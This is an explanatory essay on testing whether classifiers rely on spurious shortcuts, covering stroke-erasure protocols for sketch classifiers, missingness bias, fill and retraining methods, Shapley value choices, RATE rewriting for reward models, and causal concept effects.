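An earlier classifier therefore influenced which strokes are in the data. Suppose 1,000 players all plan to draw a sail, then a hull, then water. The game's network recognises 600 drawings before the water is added and another 250 after, and never recognises the last 150. The water then appears in only 400 drawings, which include 29 percent of the recognised ones and all of the unrecognised ones. A researcher who trains a new classifier only on recognised drawings, to avoid poor ones, will give it a much weaker correlation between water and sailboats.

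The opposite effect is also possible. If the game's network had used water as a shortcut, many rounds would have ended as soon as the player drew some. Nearly all the recognised sailboats would then have water, and some would lack details the player was about to add, such as a flag. A new classifier trained on these drawings could learn the same shortcut without any contact with the game's network.

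Deselaers and Walker report that when the network failed to recognise a correct drawing, some players added details and others scribbled it out and tried again. Extra details and scribbles should therefore be more common in drawings that were hard for the network to recognise. The network also kept learning from new drawings, so its influence on what players drew may have changed over time.

A tester can examine part of this effect because the files record whether the game recognised each drawing and, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, when it was created. Comparing how often water appears in recognised and unrecognised drawings would show how much the two groups differ, but it wouldn't recover the strokes that players had no time to draw.

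Other classifiers also reach the right answer before a drawing is complete. *PSDoodle* (2022) describes a tool that searches for app screens from quick drawings of icons. Drawings of an avatar had 3.8 strokes on average, but the tool ranked the correct class first after an average of 2.9. The later strokes are redundant for the label, though they may still change the score. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) describes a game in which the player uncovers the parts of a hidden drawing that seem most important until an AI model recognises the object. The player earns more points for doing so quickly. This is like adding parts to a blank page, and it finds parts that are sufficient for the model to recognise the object.

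For CommonSketch, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each drawing. If the caption didn't contain the right label, they discarded the drawing and the volunteer drew it again. The collection therefore contains only drawings that GPT-4o could name, which makes it less suitable for studying drawings that a model gets wrong.

### A protocol for one suspected stroke

Suppose a tester suspects that a line of water raises the score for "sailboat" relative to "tent". The tester chooses a sailboat drawing that has water and another stroke to serve as a control. The control should not be part of the boat, so a cloud would work better than a mast. It should also be about as long as the water line, since erasing a longer stroke removes more ink. If the classifier receives the drawing as a sequence of strokes, the control should come at a similar point in that sequence. If every other stroke belongs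 to the boat, the tester needs a different drawing.

The tester then makes one edit at a time, always starting from the original. After each one, the program should redraw the sketch at its original scale. If it enlarges the remaining strokes to fill the canvas, erasing the water will also make the boat bigger. An invented classifier might give these results:

| Drawing | Edit | Log-odds of sailboat against tent |
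|---|---|---|
| Sailboat | None | 2.0 |
| Sailboat | Erase the water | 0.8 |
| Sailboat | Erase the cloud | 1.8 |
| Sailboat | Move the water to the top of the page | 1.0 |
| Sailboat | Move the cloud the same distance across the sky | 1.9 |
| Tent | None | −3.0 |
| Tent | Add the water below the tent | −1.2 |
| Tent | Add a fence of equal length in the same place | −2.7 |

The part of the erase effect that is specific to the water is the score without the control minus the score without the water:

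$$s(x_{\setminus c}) - s(x_{\setminus f}) = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$$

The same subtraction gives 0.9 for moving the water. For the add edit, the tester subtracts the tent's score with the fence from its score with the water, which gives 1.5. All three results support the suspicion, although no edit changed a label. The effect is larger for the tent, which has no hull to compensate for missing water.

Moving the water lowered the score almost as much as erasing it. This classifier therefore relies on a line at the bottom of the page, and the same line in the sky adds very little to the score. If erasing the water had lowered the score but moving it had not, the classifier would be responding to the line wherever it was. If moving the water had lowered the score more than erasing it, the water at the top would be evidence against "sailboat", perhaps because the classifier treats it as part of some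 other object.

If a classifier receives a drawing as a list of strokes, the tester can also change their order, for example by moving the water stroke to the front. The finished picture stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the order. The effect may depend on which positions in the list the stroke moves between. In the SketchXAI network, the internal codes for early positions are distinct, while those for later positions are increasingly alike. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training drawings with many strokes.

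The choice of drawing matters too, because players draw the same thing in different ways. Pera and colleagues grouped the drawings of each concept by appearance and found a median of two distinct forms per concept. Pizzas, for example, divide into slices and whole pies. A classifier may need the water to recognize one form of sailboat, such as a bare triangle on a line, but not other forms. The tester should therefore repeat the edits on each common form before averaging over many drawings.

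Neither Qu and colleagues nor Bandyopadhyay and colleagues planted a shortcut in their training drawings, so they had no known answer for checking how often this protocol is right. A researcher could easily build such a test by adding a short tick in the corner of every training sailboat, training one network on these drawings and another on the same drawings without the ticks, and applying the protocol to both. Erasing and adding the tick should have a large effect only in the first network. Adding ticks to only half of the sailboats would make the shortcut harder to detect, and testing strokes unrelated to the tick would show how often the protocol wrongly reports a shortcut.

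## What an edit changes besides the intended feature

A tester who erases the water from a photograph of a sailboat has to replace it with something. Erasing the water from a sketch leaves blank paper, but the drawing also has less ink. In either case, the classifier may respond to the missing water, to whatever replaced it, or to the oddness of the whole picture. When an edited picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, the classifier's output may have little to do with the feature the tester meant to remove.

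### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the method of removal affects the result. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacked out more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and recorded how ResNet-50's output changed. One photograph showed a flatworm. Whichever patches they blacked out, the network mislabeled it, for example as "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". With randomly chosen patches, the label was "crossword puzzle", which is plausible for a picture full of black squares but unrelated to the flatworm.

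The same drift appeared across the whole set. On the original photographs, ResNet-50 spread its labels fairly evenly over the classes. After Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each photograph, the labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this effect missingness bias.

ResNet-50 still changed its labels quickly when the patches that seemed least relevant were blacked out first. A tester who covered an irrelevant corner of one of these pictures could therefore have seen the label change and concluded that the network relied on that corner.

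To find out whether the network was still using the visible parts, the researchers compared each new label with the original in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Once 25 percent of the picture was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones. This comparison included only photographs whose label had changed, so the network didn't necessarily fail on every picture. But when the label did change, the new one was more likely to reflect the black patches than the rest of the photograph.

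A tester who sees a label like "crossword puzzle" at least knows that something has gone wrong, but a classifier with only two labels gives no such sign. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A tester who had covered a ruler or a caption in that scan might have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. Google PAIR's cat-and-dog classifier also had only two labels, but the tester could move the black box around the image and see that covering the corner had the largest effect.

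Sridhar and colleagues use a measure of missingness bias that compares how often the model gives each label before and after random removals:

$$B = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of original inputs that receive label *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of edited inputs that receive it. If a classifier labels half of the original drawings "sailboat" and half "tent", but labels 90 percent of the edited ones "tent", *B* is 0.37. If the shares stay at 50 percent, *B* is 0. The measure can miss errors that balance out. If the edits caused the classifier to swap every "sailboat" and "tent" label, *B* would still be 0, so the tester should also count how many individual labels changed.

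### Eight colours, eight explanations

The choice of black is arbitrary, so Jain and colleagues tested eight fill colours with LIME, which removes many different combinations of regions from a picture, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each region contributed. For each pair of colours, they counted how many of the most important regions the two explanations shared. ResNet-50's explanations agreed little more than random choices of regions would. For the same network and photograph, a tester who used grey could therefore have found a different "most important" region than one who used black.

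The bias also undermined the deletion test described earlier, measured here by how many labels change. The researchers blacked out the regions of ResNet-50's input ranked highest by four sets of importance scores: its own, those of a second ResNet-50 with a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. ResNet-50's labels changed at about the same rate for all four, because the black patches did so much damage that their location hardly mattered.

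Leaving out a vision transformer's tokens, as in the token search described earlier, largely avoided these problems. ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights (ResNet-50 has 26 million), kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. In the test with four sets of scores, ViT-S's own explanation changed the labels fastest, as it should. Its explanations also agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but only because leaving out tokens doesn't use a colour.

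This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers coped better than convolutional networks with covered pictures, so the architecture probably accounts for some of the improvement. But it is not enough by itself, because the network that mislabelled the brain scan was also a transformer. Sridhar and colleagues had blacked out its patches instead of dropping the tokens.

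A tester who can only use a convolutional network can instead retrain it with patches missing. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network changed its labels much less often when patches were missing, and the test could again distinguish its own explanations from random ones. Retraining made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens.

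Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts only its outputs. It multiplies the list of raw scores *z* by a matrix *W* and adds a list of constants *b*:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The researchers fit *W* and *b* so that the corrected output for an edited input matches the classifier's original label for the complete input. This takes 6 numbers for two labels and about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They warn that such a large correction may fit the examples used to make it but fail on others. They report that the method consistently reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables, and often worked as well as retraining or better.

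The correction has a drawback for someone looking for shortcuts, because it is fitted to restore the original label whatever is missing. If a random removal covers a feature that the classifier uses, the score should fall, but the fitting procedure treats the lower score as an error. The constant is the safest part of the correction because it shifts the scores of all edited inputs equally, so it cancels when the tester subtracts the score for a control edit.

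### Fills that put the feature back

Another remedy is to fill the gap with something that could plausibly have been there. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared three simple fills (the average colour, a blur and random colours) with three that continue the surroundings into the gap. The simplest of the latter averaged nearby pixels, and the other two were neural networks trained to complete pictures.

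In one test, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured the probability that a ResNet gave to the correct label after each fill. The probability was consistently highest with fills from the two neural networks. They take this as a sign of good fills, because losing random pixels should not hide what a picture shows.

For a tester who wants to remove a feature, however, a high score could also be a sign of failure. When someone erases the water around a boat, the most plausible content for the gap is more water. If the share *r* of the fills contains the feature again, and a restored feature works as well as the original, the average effect that the tester measures is

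$$E_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)\,E_f$$

If removing water changes the classifier's log-odds by 2, but the generator redraws the water three times out of four, the measured effect averages only 0.5, which a tester could mistake for weak reliance. The more closely a feature accompanies its label, the more likely the generator is to restore it, so the problem is worst for the strongest spurious correlations. A tester can reduce the problem by checking the filled pictures and discarding those that still contain water, but this takes time and may leave only unusual scenes.

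Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be only as good as the generator. The method takes about a minute per picture on one graphics processor because it searches for the smallest important region and needs new fills throughout the search. Filling a single region that the tester has already chosen is much faster.

They also found that searching for the smallest region to remove was more prone to artefacts than searching for the smallest region to keep. They suspect that lowering one label's score is too easy, since any change that favours one of the other 999 ImageNet labels will do, whereas raising a particular label's score is harder. This suggests that a side effect is more likely to be mistaken for a successful erase edit than for a successful add edit.

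Plausible replacements can work badly for text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models adapted to classify text. The five methods are deleting the tokens, replacing them with a special mask token, setting their internal codes to zero, preventing the network from attending to them, and averaging over plausible replacements suggested by a language model.

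The mask token and the attention method preserved accuracy best. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method. One likely reason is that a plausible word adds new evidence. If the tester removes "dull" from "the film was dull", the language model may suggest "great", which keeps the sentence natural but reverses its meaning. A mask token adds no opinion of the film, although it makes the sentence less natural.

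### Retraining on edited inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the same problem by making the edited inputs familiar. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), tests whether an explanation tool has found the important pixels. It has four steps:

1. Use the tool to rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
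2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures. A larger drop means the tool found more useful pixels.

The researchers showed why retraining matters by replacing a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The original ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of the unedited pictures correctly, but only 0.5 percent of the edited ones. Networks trained on edited pictures reached 63.53 percent on them. The edited pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the labels, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures with so many pixels replaced.

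Retraining takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 sets of rankings, Hooker and colleagues created 540 edited datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each. The larger problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one the tester wanted to understand. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that when accuracy drops after retraining, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network too.

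If accuracy holds up after retraining without a feature, the result is harder to interpret than a drop. As with the SketchXAI network trained without location, a sailboat classifier trained on drawings without water may compensate by relying more on the hull. The original classifier may still rely on water and mislabel tents on a lake shore as sailboats.

An artificial example in Hooker and colleagues' paper shows how different the two questions can be. Each input *x* has 16 features, and the label depends on whether a hidden number *z* is positive:

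$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

Only the first four entries of *a* differ from zero, so only four features carry information about *z*. The *η* term is noise that all 16 features share in different amounts, and *ε* adds a little more noise. The researchers started by removing the 12 uninformative features. The original linear model soon lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until all 12, or 75 percent of the features, were gone.

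Hooker and colleagues use this example to show that testing without retraining can make a bad ranking look good. But the formula permits another reading, because a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. The original model then relies on those 12 features, and erasing them correctly shows this. A retrained model stays accurate without them because it can learn to cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Retraining therefore tests whether a new model needs the erased features, not whether the original model used them.

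Retraining can also introduce new shortcuts. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If only the sailboat images have a grey strip where the water used to be, the network can learn that a grey strip means "sailboat". Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a different weakness in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Processing a tool's maps further without using the classifier could improve their ROAR scores, even though this cannot add information about the classifier. They trace the problem to a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

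Hase and colleagues wanted to test individual predictions of the model people would use, so they included edited inputs in its training from the start. For each text, they added a copy with the same label and 50 to 95 percent of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by as much as 22.9 points. It also meant that the choice of removal method hardly mattered any more.

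Training on edited drawings works best for a developer who can still decide how to train the model. If the classifier is already in use, this again produces a different classifier. The training may also strengthen a shortcut. If a program removes random strokes from sailboats and keeps the label, some drawings will lose the hull but keep the water. The classifier then learns to answer "sailboat" when water is the only clue left. To avoid this, a developer could check which features remain before adding a drawing to the training set.

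### Whether strange inputs are allowed

Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy drops because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues share the concern about unfamiliar inputs, but they say that in a single trained model, the output clearly changed because the tester replaced some features. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about another model with different training data.

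They also object to strange inputs for another reason, illustrated by a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always gives the same input, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that input depends on the network's random starting weights and other choices by the developer. Suppose two versions of the model both give "awful" log-odds of 3 for "negative", but one gives the mask token −1 and the other gives it 2. Erasing the word has an effect of 4 in the first version and 1 in the second, even though both treat "awful" identically. People expect this number to reflect what the model learned about the word, but here it mostly reflects incidental details of training.

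*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) offers a counterargument. It distinguishes an object's real features from the values entered into the algorithm. Hulls and water may always occur together in the world, but a person can enter one without the other, and only the entered values cause the output. Although the paper does not discuss off-distribution inputs, its argument implies that any input is allowed.

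The main example uses two features, called hull and water here, that are always equal and are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Suppose the classifier outputs the value of hull. Calculating Shapley values requires the classifier's output when only some of the features are given, and there are two ways to fill in the others.

The conditional method fills in values that fit the known ones. Without any information, the average output is 1/2. Once the program knows that there is water, it infers that there is a hull, so the output rises to 1. Water therefore contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its Shapley value is

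$$\phi_W = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+0\right) = \frac{1}{4}$$

The classifier never uses water, so this is a strange result for a measure of reliance. The marginal method draws the hull at random, independently of the water. The average output stays at 1/2 when water is present, so water's value is 0. But to get this correct result, the program has to run the classifier on drawings with water and no hull, which never occur in the data.

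Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, where each feature's contribution is known, and the marginal method was more accurate. This supports their claim about what reliance means, but it doesn't resolve the concern about strange inputs. A linear model applies the same linear formula to every input, so unusual inputs can't cause errors like the crossword puzzle predictions.

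The opposing view is that such inputs misrepresent how a model behaves in use. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations should use only inputs that resemble the data, because others can give incorrect explanations and hide an indirect dependence on sensitive attributes. A lending model might ignore an applicant's ethnic background but use a postcode closely correlated with it. Changing only the entry for ethnic background would then have no effect on the model's decisions. The conditional method would still give ethnic background some credit, just as it gave water credit for the hull. This credit would be a mistake in an account of which entries the model uses, but it would help show whether the model's decisions correlate with ethnic background.

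*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes classifiers that agree on realistic data, each with an accuracy of at least 99.5 percent, but behave differently on inputs that never occur. Changing a model's behaviour only on these unrealistic inputs could considerably change its marginal Shapley values. Someone could exploit this to conceal a model's use of a sensitive attribute, a danger that Sridhar and colleagues also mention. The conditional method also produced errors in these experiments when the features were strongly correlated.

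*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the marginal and conditional methods depends on the application. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the same trade-off. The marginal method tests combinations of feature values that never arise, while the conditional method inherits the errors of the program that estimates which combinations are likely. The marginal method shows which inputs the function depends on, and the conditional method shows how the outputs vary with a feature in data like these.

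A search for shortcuts mainly concerns the first question, because a classifier that uses only the hull should not be described as relying on the water. The search also cannot stay entirely within the training data, since a shortcut becomes visible when the correlation breaks. But some unusual inputs are more useful than others. A tent on a lake shore may be missing from the training data, but people camp beside lakes and will photograph or draw the scene. A tent with a black rectangle across it is unlikely to reach the classifier except in a test. If both edits change the label, both reveal something about the function, but only the lake-shore edit also predicts a mistake that users are likely to see.

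### Rewriting a text twice

An edit can produce a natural input and still change more than the tester intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers and help train it to give better ones. A developer may want to know whether a reward model favours long answers or positive ones. Comparing existing answers is unreliable because, for example, the negative ones may also contain more typing errors. The developer can instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer and change only the sentiment, but the rewriter may also correct the typing errors.

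Reber and colleagues handle these side effects by rewriting every text twice. Let *R* be the reward model's score for an answer *y*, and let Re(*y*, 0) and Re(*y*, 1) be rewrites without and with the attribute. For an answer that has the attribute, the ordinary comparison is

$$\tilde{\delta} = R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

RATE replaces the original with a text that the rewriter has changed and then changed back:

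$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Both texts in the second formula have been through the rewriter, so the other changes it tends to make affect both scores. For an answer that lacks the attribute, RATE first adds it and then removes it, and again subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it. The average over answers that had the attribute corresponds to an erase edit, and the average over those that lacked it corresponds to an add edit. Reber and colleagues warn that the two averages can differ substantially.

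To test the method, they chose an attribute that should not matter, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. The rewriter was GPT-4o, which tended to correct the errors without being asked. Two of the reviews had these scores:

| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
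|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The reward model scored the first review lower than its single rewrite because of the review's typing errors, which were missing from both rewritten versions. With only the single rewrite for comparison, the opening vowel would seem to have lowered the score. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added errors to the vowel reviews, while RATE's stayed near zero. Because the researchers had planted the side effect themselves, this is strong evidence that the second rewrite removed the bias in this case.

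For several leading reward models, simple averages of existing answers gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, which suggests that the models' preference for long answers may be partly an illusion. Nobody knows the true effect for these models, so the result depends on whether RATE's two assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if GPT-4o corrects typing errors as often when making a review positive as when making it negative. It fails if adding detail introduces mistakes but removing detail does not. The second assumption is that the side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the score. If a correction adds 2 points to one version's score, it must also add 2 points to the other's, or subtracting one score from the other will not fully cancel its effect.

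A tester could apply the same idea to photographs by asking an image editor to remove the water from a sailboat picture and then to put water back. Comparing the two edited pictures would cancel any general softening of the image. But if the editor also shortened the hull, the second assumption could fail. In the sailboat classifier with two redundant features, water matters more when the hull is missing, so damaging the hull equally in both pictures would still change the measured effect of water. The water the editor puts back also has to resemble the original, or the tester will measure the effect of the editor's water instead.

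### Blank paper and the missing hull

Sketches avoid some of these difficulties. Chang and colleagues note that filling gaps with a background colour suits simple images with a constant background, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. Sketches are similar, since a gap filled this way looks like the blank paper in every other drawing.

Deleting a stroke is also a less unusual change for a network that takes strokes as input than dropping tokens is for a vision transformer. A transformer for photographs may have been trained only on full grids of tiles, but drawings already vary in their number of strokes, so having one fewer is not unusual in itself.

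Deleting a feature from a drawing can leave the remaining strokes in a very strange arrangement. A sailboat drawing looks ordinary without the water, but deleting the hull leaves a sail hovering above a line of water. If deleting the hull lowers the log-odds of "sailboat" by 3, the hull may have been strong evidence for the label, or the gap may have made the picture resemble something else.

Losing ink can also affect the score. Suppose the hull contains 40 dark pixels, and the classifier lowers the log-odds of "sailboat" by 0.01 for every dark pixel erased. If erasing the hull lowers the log-odds by 3, then 0.4 of that fall comes from the lost ink, and erasing any other 40 dark pixels would have caused it too. The tester can remove this part by erasing a control stroke of the same length, such as one in a cloud, and subtracting the fall it causes. This corrects less for the strangeness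 of the edited drawing, because a boat without a cloud is normal, unlike a boat without a hull.

The tester can keep the amount of ink constant by replacing the hull with a meaningless scribble of equal length, though the scribble may count as evidence for another label. Erasing the hull and replacing it have different side effects, so if both lower the classifier's score by a similar amount, that is better evidence that the hull matters than either result alone.

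Some drawings from the Quick, Draw! game are unfinished, so a drawing with a part erased may still resemble real examples. If players usually draw the water last, many real sailboats will lack it, whereas if they usually draw the hull early, few will have a sail and water but no hull. The tester can check by looking for real drawings with the same combination of parts as the edited one.

A tester can also measure missingness bias by deleting random strokes from drawings of many categories and comparing how often the classifier gives each label before and after. If it labels the edited drawings more often as things people draw with very few lines, such as mountains, it is responding to sparse drawings much as ResNet-50 responded to black squares.

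## From a changed prediction to a claim that the model relies on a shortcut

Suppose erasing the line of water changes a classifier's label for a drawing from "sailboat" to "tent", and the tester has checked that the classifier isn't simply responding to a sparser drawing. This is still only part of the case for a shortcut. The full case has five premises, and some of them aren't about the edited drawing at all:

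| Premise | Evidence it needs | Can edits supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed only the water | Inspection of the edited drawing, and a second way of erasing the water | Partly |
| The prediction changed because the water was missing | The same kind of edit on a control stroke | Yes, if the edit was clean |
| The effect holds across inputs | The same edits on a sample of drawings that the tester did not pick for their results | Yes |
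| Water is incidental to the label | A judgement about what "sailboat" means | No |
| The reliance came from a correlation in the training data | A count of how often water accompanies sailboats there, and a second classifier trained without the correlation | No |

A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so any difference between its outputs for two versions of a drawing must come from the edit. A doctor testing a drug can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't both take the drug and go without it at the same time. But an edit to the water may also change something else, such as the amount of ink, so the water may not be what changed the output.

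### Changing a feature instead of observing it

Comparing a classifier's average output on ordinary drawings with and without water is an observation, and it can give a very different answer from an intervention, such as erasing or adding the water. Suppose a classifier uses only the hull, and gives "sailboat" a probability of 0.88 with a hull and 0.12 without one. If 90 percent of the drawings with water have a hull, but only 10 percent of those without water do, the average probabilities are about 0.80 and 0.20. The difference of about 0.6 comes entirely from the hulls, and erasing the water would not change the classifier's output.

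Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure of what an intervention does on average:

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here *I* is an image, *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output, such as the probability of one label, and *C* is 1 if the image contains the feature and 0 if it does not. The *do* notation, from causal statistics, means that the tester sets *C* to a value instead of selecting images that already have it. The subscript *g* stands for the process that produces the images, so the result may depend on whether the tester pastes the feature in or has a generative model draw it. In medical trials, the same quantity is called the average treatment effect.

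For a drawing that has water, setting *C* to 0 is an erase edit. For a drawing without water, setting *C* to 1 is an add edit. The causal concept effect therefore averages the effects of both edits over a collection of drawings, so it depends on which drawings are in the collection. In the sailboat classifier with two redundant features, water had an effect of 1 on a complete sailboat and 3 on a tent. The average is 2 if the collection has equal numbers of each, but 1.2 if 90 percent of the drawings are complete sailboats. Effects with opposite signs also cancel. If water raises the score by 1 in half of the drawings and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average is 0 although the classifier uses water in every drawing. A tester should therefore report the individual effects as well as their average.

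Goyal and colleagues compared intervention with observation on two artificial collections. In one, each image contained a single bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The incidental feature was the colour, red or green. In the other, the classifier had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the incidental feature was an object that the researchers had pasted into some of the photographs. They varied how often the feature appeared in each class, trained a classifier each time, and measured both differences in its output:

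| Share of each class with the feature | Bars: observed | Bars: after intervention | Rooms: observed | Rooms: after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The observed difference was too large in every case. In the top row, the bar classifier did not use colour, but its average output still differed by 0.21 between red and green bars because more of the red ones were horizontal. TCAV, a popular explanation method that looks for a concept in a network's internal activations, had the same weakness. When 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red, recolouring a bar did not change the classifier's prediction, but TCAV still gave colour the highest possible score of 1.0.

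The definition assumes that a tester can change one feature without changing any others. For photographs of faces and other natural images, Goyal and colleagues had to rely on a generative model to do this, and they suggest checking it in two ways. The first treats the label itself as the feature, since changing a handwritten 3 into a 7 should have a very large effect. The second uses a dummy feature unrelated to the label, which should have almost no effect. On coloured digits, changing the label had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the dummy feature had an effect of 0.003. Estimates that fail either check are probably wrong, though passing both doesn't prove them right. A person who edits sketches can run the same checks by erasing the whole boat from some drawings and a stray dot from others.

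### Fur colour in small steps

An average over many images may not apply to the image being tested. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler therefore changed one property of one photograph in many small steps. They used an image-editing model with a setting that controls how strongly it follows a text instruction. As they raised the setting, the fur of a light-coloured dog gradually turned black.

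They ran these pictures through three networks that label photographs as cats or dogs. One had learned from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. To measure how much each network responded, Penzel and Denzler calculated the average size of the change in its output from step to step:

$$\mathbb{E}[|\nabla_X|] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\right|$$

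Here *F* is the network's output, the *I* terms are the *N* pictures in order of fur colour, and a program estimates each gradient from neighbouring pictures. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the formula reduces to the absolute difference between the two outputs, according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper. Using many pictures can reveal effects that two would miss. For example, an age classifier might raise its estimate as brown hair turns grey and lower it as the hair turns platinum blond.

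The researchers also darkened the background of the same photograph. The results were:

| Network | Fur: score | Fur: label changes? | Background: score | Background: label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six scores were statistically significant at the 0.01 level. Penzel and Denzler tested this by shuffling the outputs into 10,000 random orders and comparing the original score with the scores of the shuffled lists. If the order of the pictures didn't matter, the original score would look like one of the shuffled scores.

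The test is easy to pass, even when the output barely changes. Suppose the output rises evenly from 0.500 to 0.506 over seven pictures, in steps of 0.001. Almost any shuffling puts distant values next to each other and makes the average step larger. If the score simply uses the differences between neighbours, only the original order and its reverse, out of 5,040 possible orders, have steps this small. The p-value is therefore 0.0004, although the total change is less than one percentage point. A network's output usually changes smoothly when a picture does, so the test will find an effect for nearly any property that the network doesn't ignore completely. A significant result shows that the response is systematic, but the response may still be small.

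The score for fur was large in all three networks, even the one with no planted shortcut. This may be partly because the score counts movement in both directions. An output that rises by 0.4 and falls back gets the same score as one that rises by 0.8 and stays there, but only the second is likely to change the label. Fur colour may also be weak evidence about the animal in ordinary photographs, and the editing model may have changed more than the colour.

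The networks were easier to tell apart when their scores were averaged over all the test photographs of dark cats. The unbiased network averaged 0.0015, and the biased ones 0.0047 and 0.0031. This is much better evidence than the result for the single dog, where the biased networks scored only about a tenth higher than the unbiased one. The clearest evidence that the biased networks had learned a shortcut came from unedited photographs. Both did much worse on test photographs with the opposite fur colours, while the unbiased network did about equally well on every set.

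A significant effect on a network's output isn't enough to show that the network relies on a shortcut. The unbiased network responds to fur colour but still recognises the dog. An unchanged label doesn't show whether a network relies on a shortcut either. It is more useful to compare the network with one trained on data without the correlation, which shows how strong a response to expect when there is no shortcut.

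Some of the edits also failed. According to the preprint, an instruction to change only the background sometimes changed the animal instead, and in one case replaced it. The researchers switched to a program that brightened or darkened the pixels towards the edges of the picture, but the unbiased network then labelled some dogs as cats. They suspect that this edit had altered the animals too. They found such problems by looking at the pictures, and they consider this check necessary with current editing models.

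### Inferring from attributions or asking directly

Penzel and Denzler compared their score with six methods that map which parts of a picture matter, including LIME and a version of SHAP. The task was to predict whether changing the fur colour would change the label. For the network trained on dark cats, their score was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best of the six methods. For the unbiased network, all the methods were right about 85 percent of the time.

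The comparison is somewhat uneven, because their score is computed from the same outputs that determine whether the label changes. With the other methods, the answer had to be inferred from how their maps changed. But a tester faces the same choice, and can make the edit and see the result, so there is little reason to infer it from a map.

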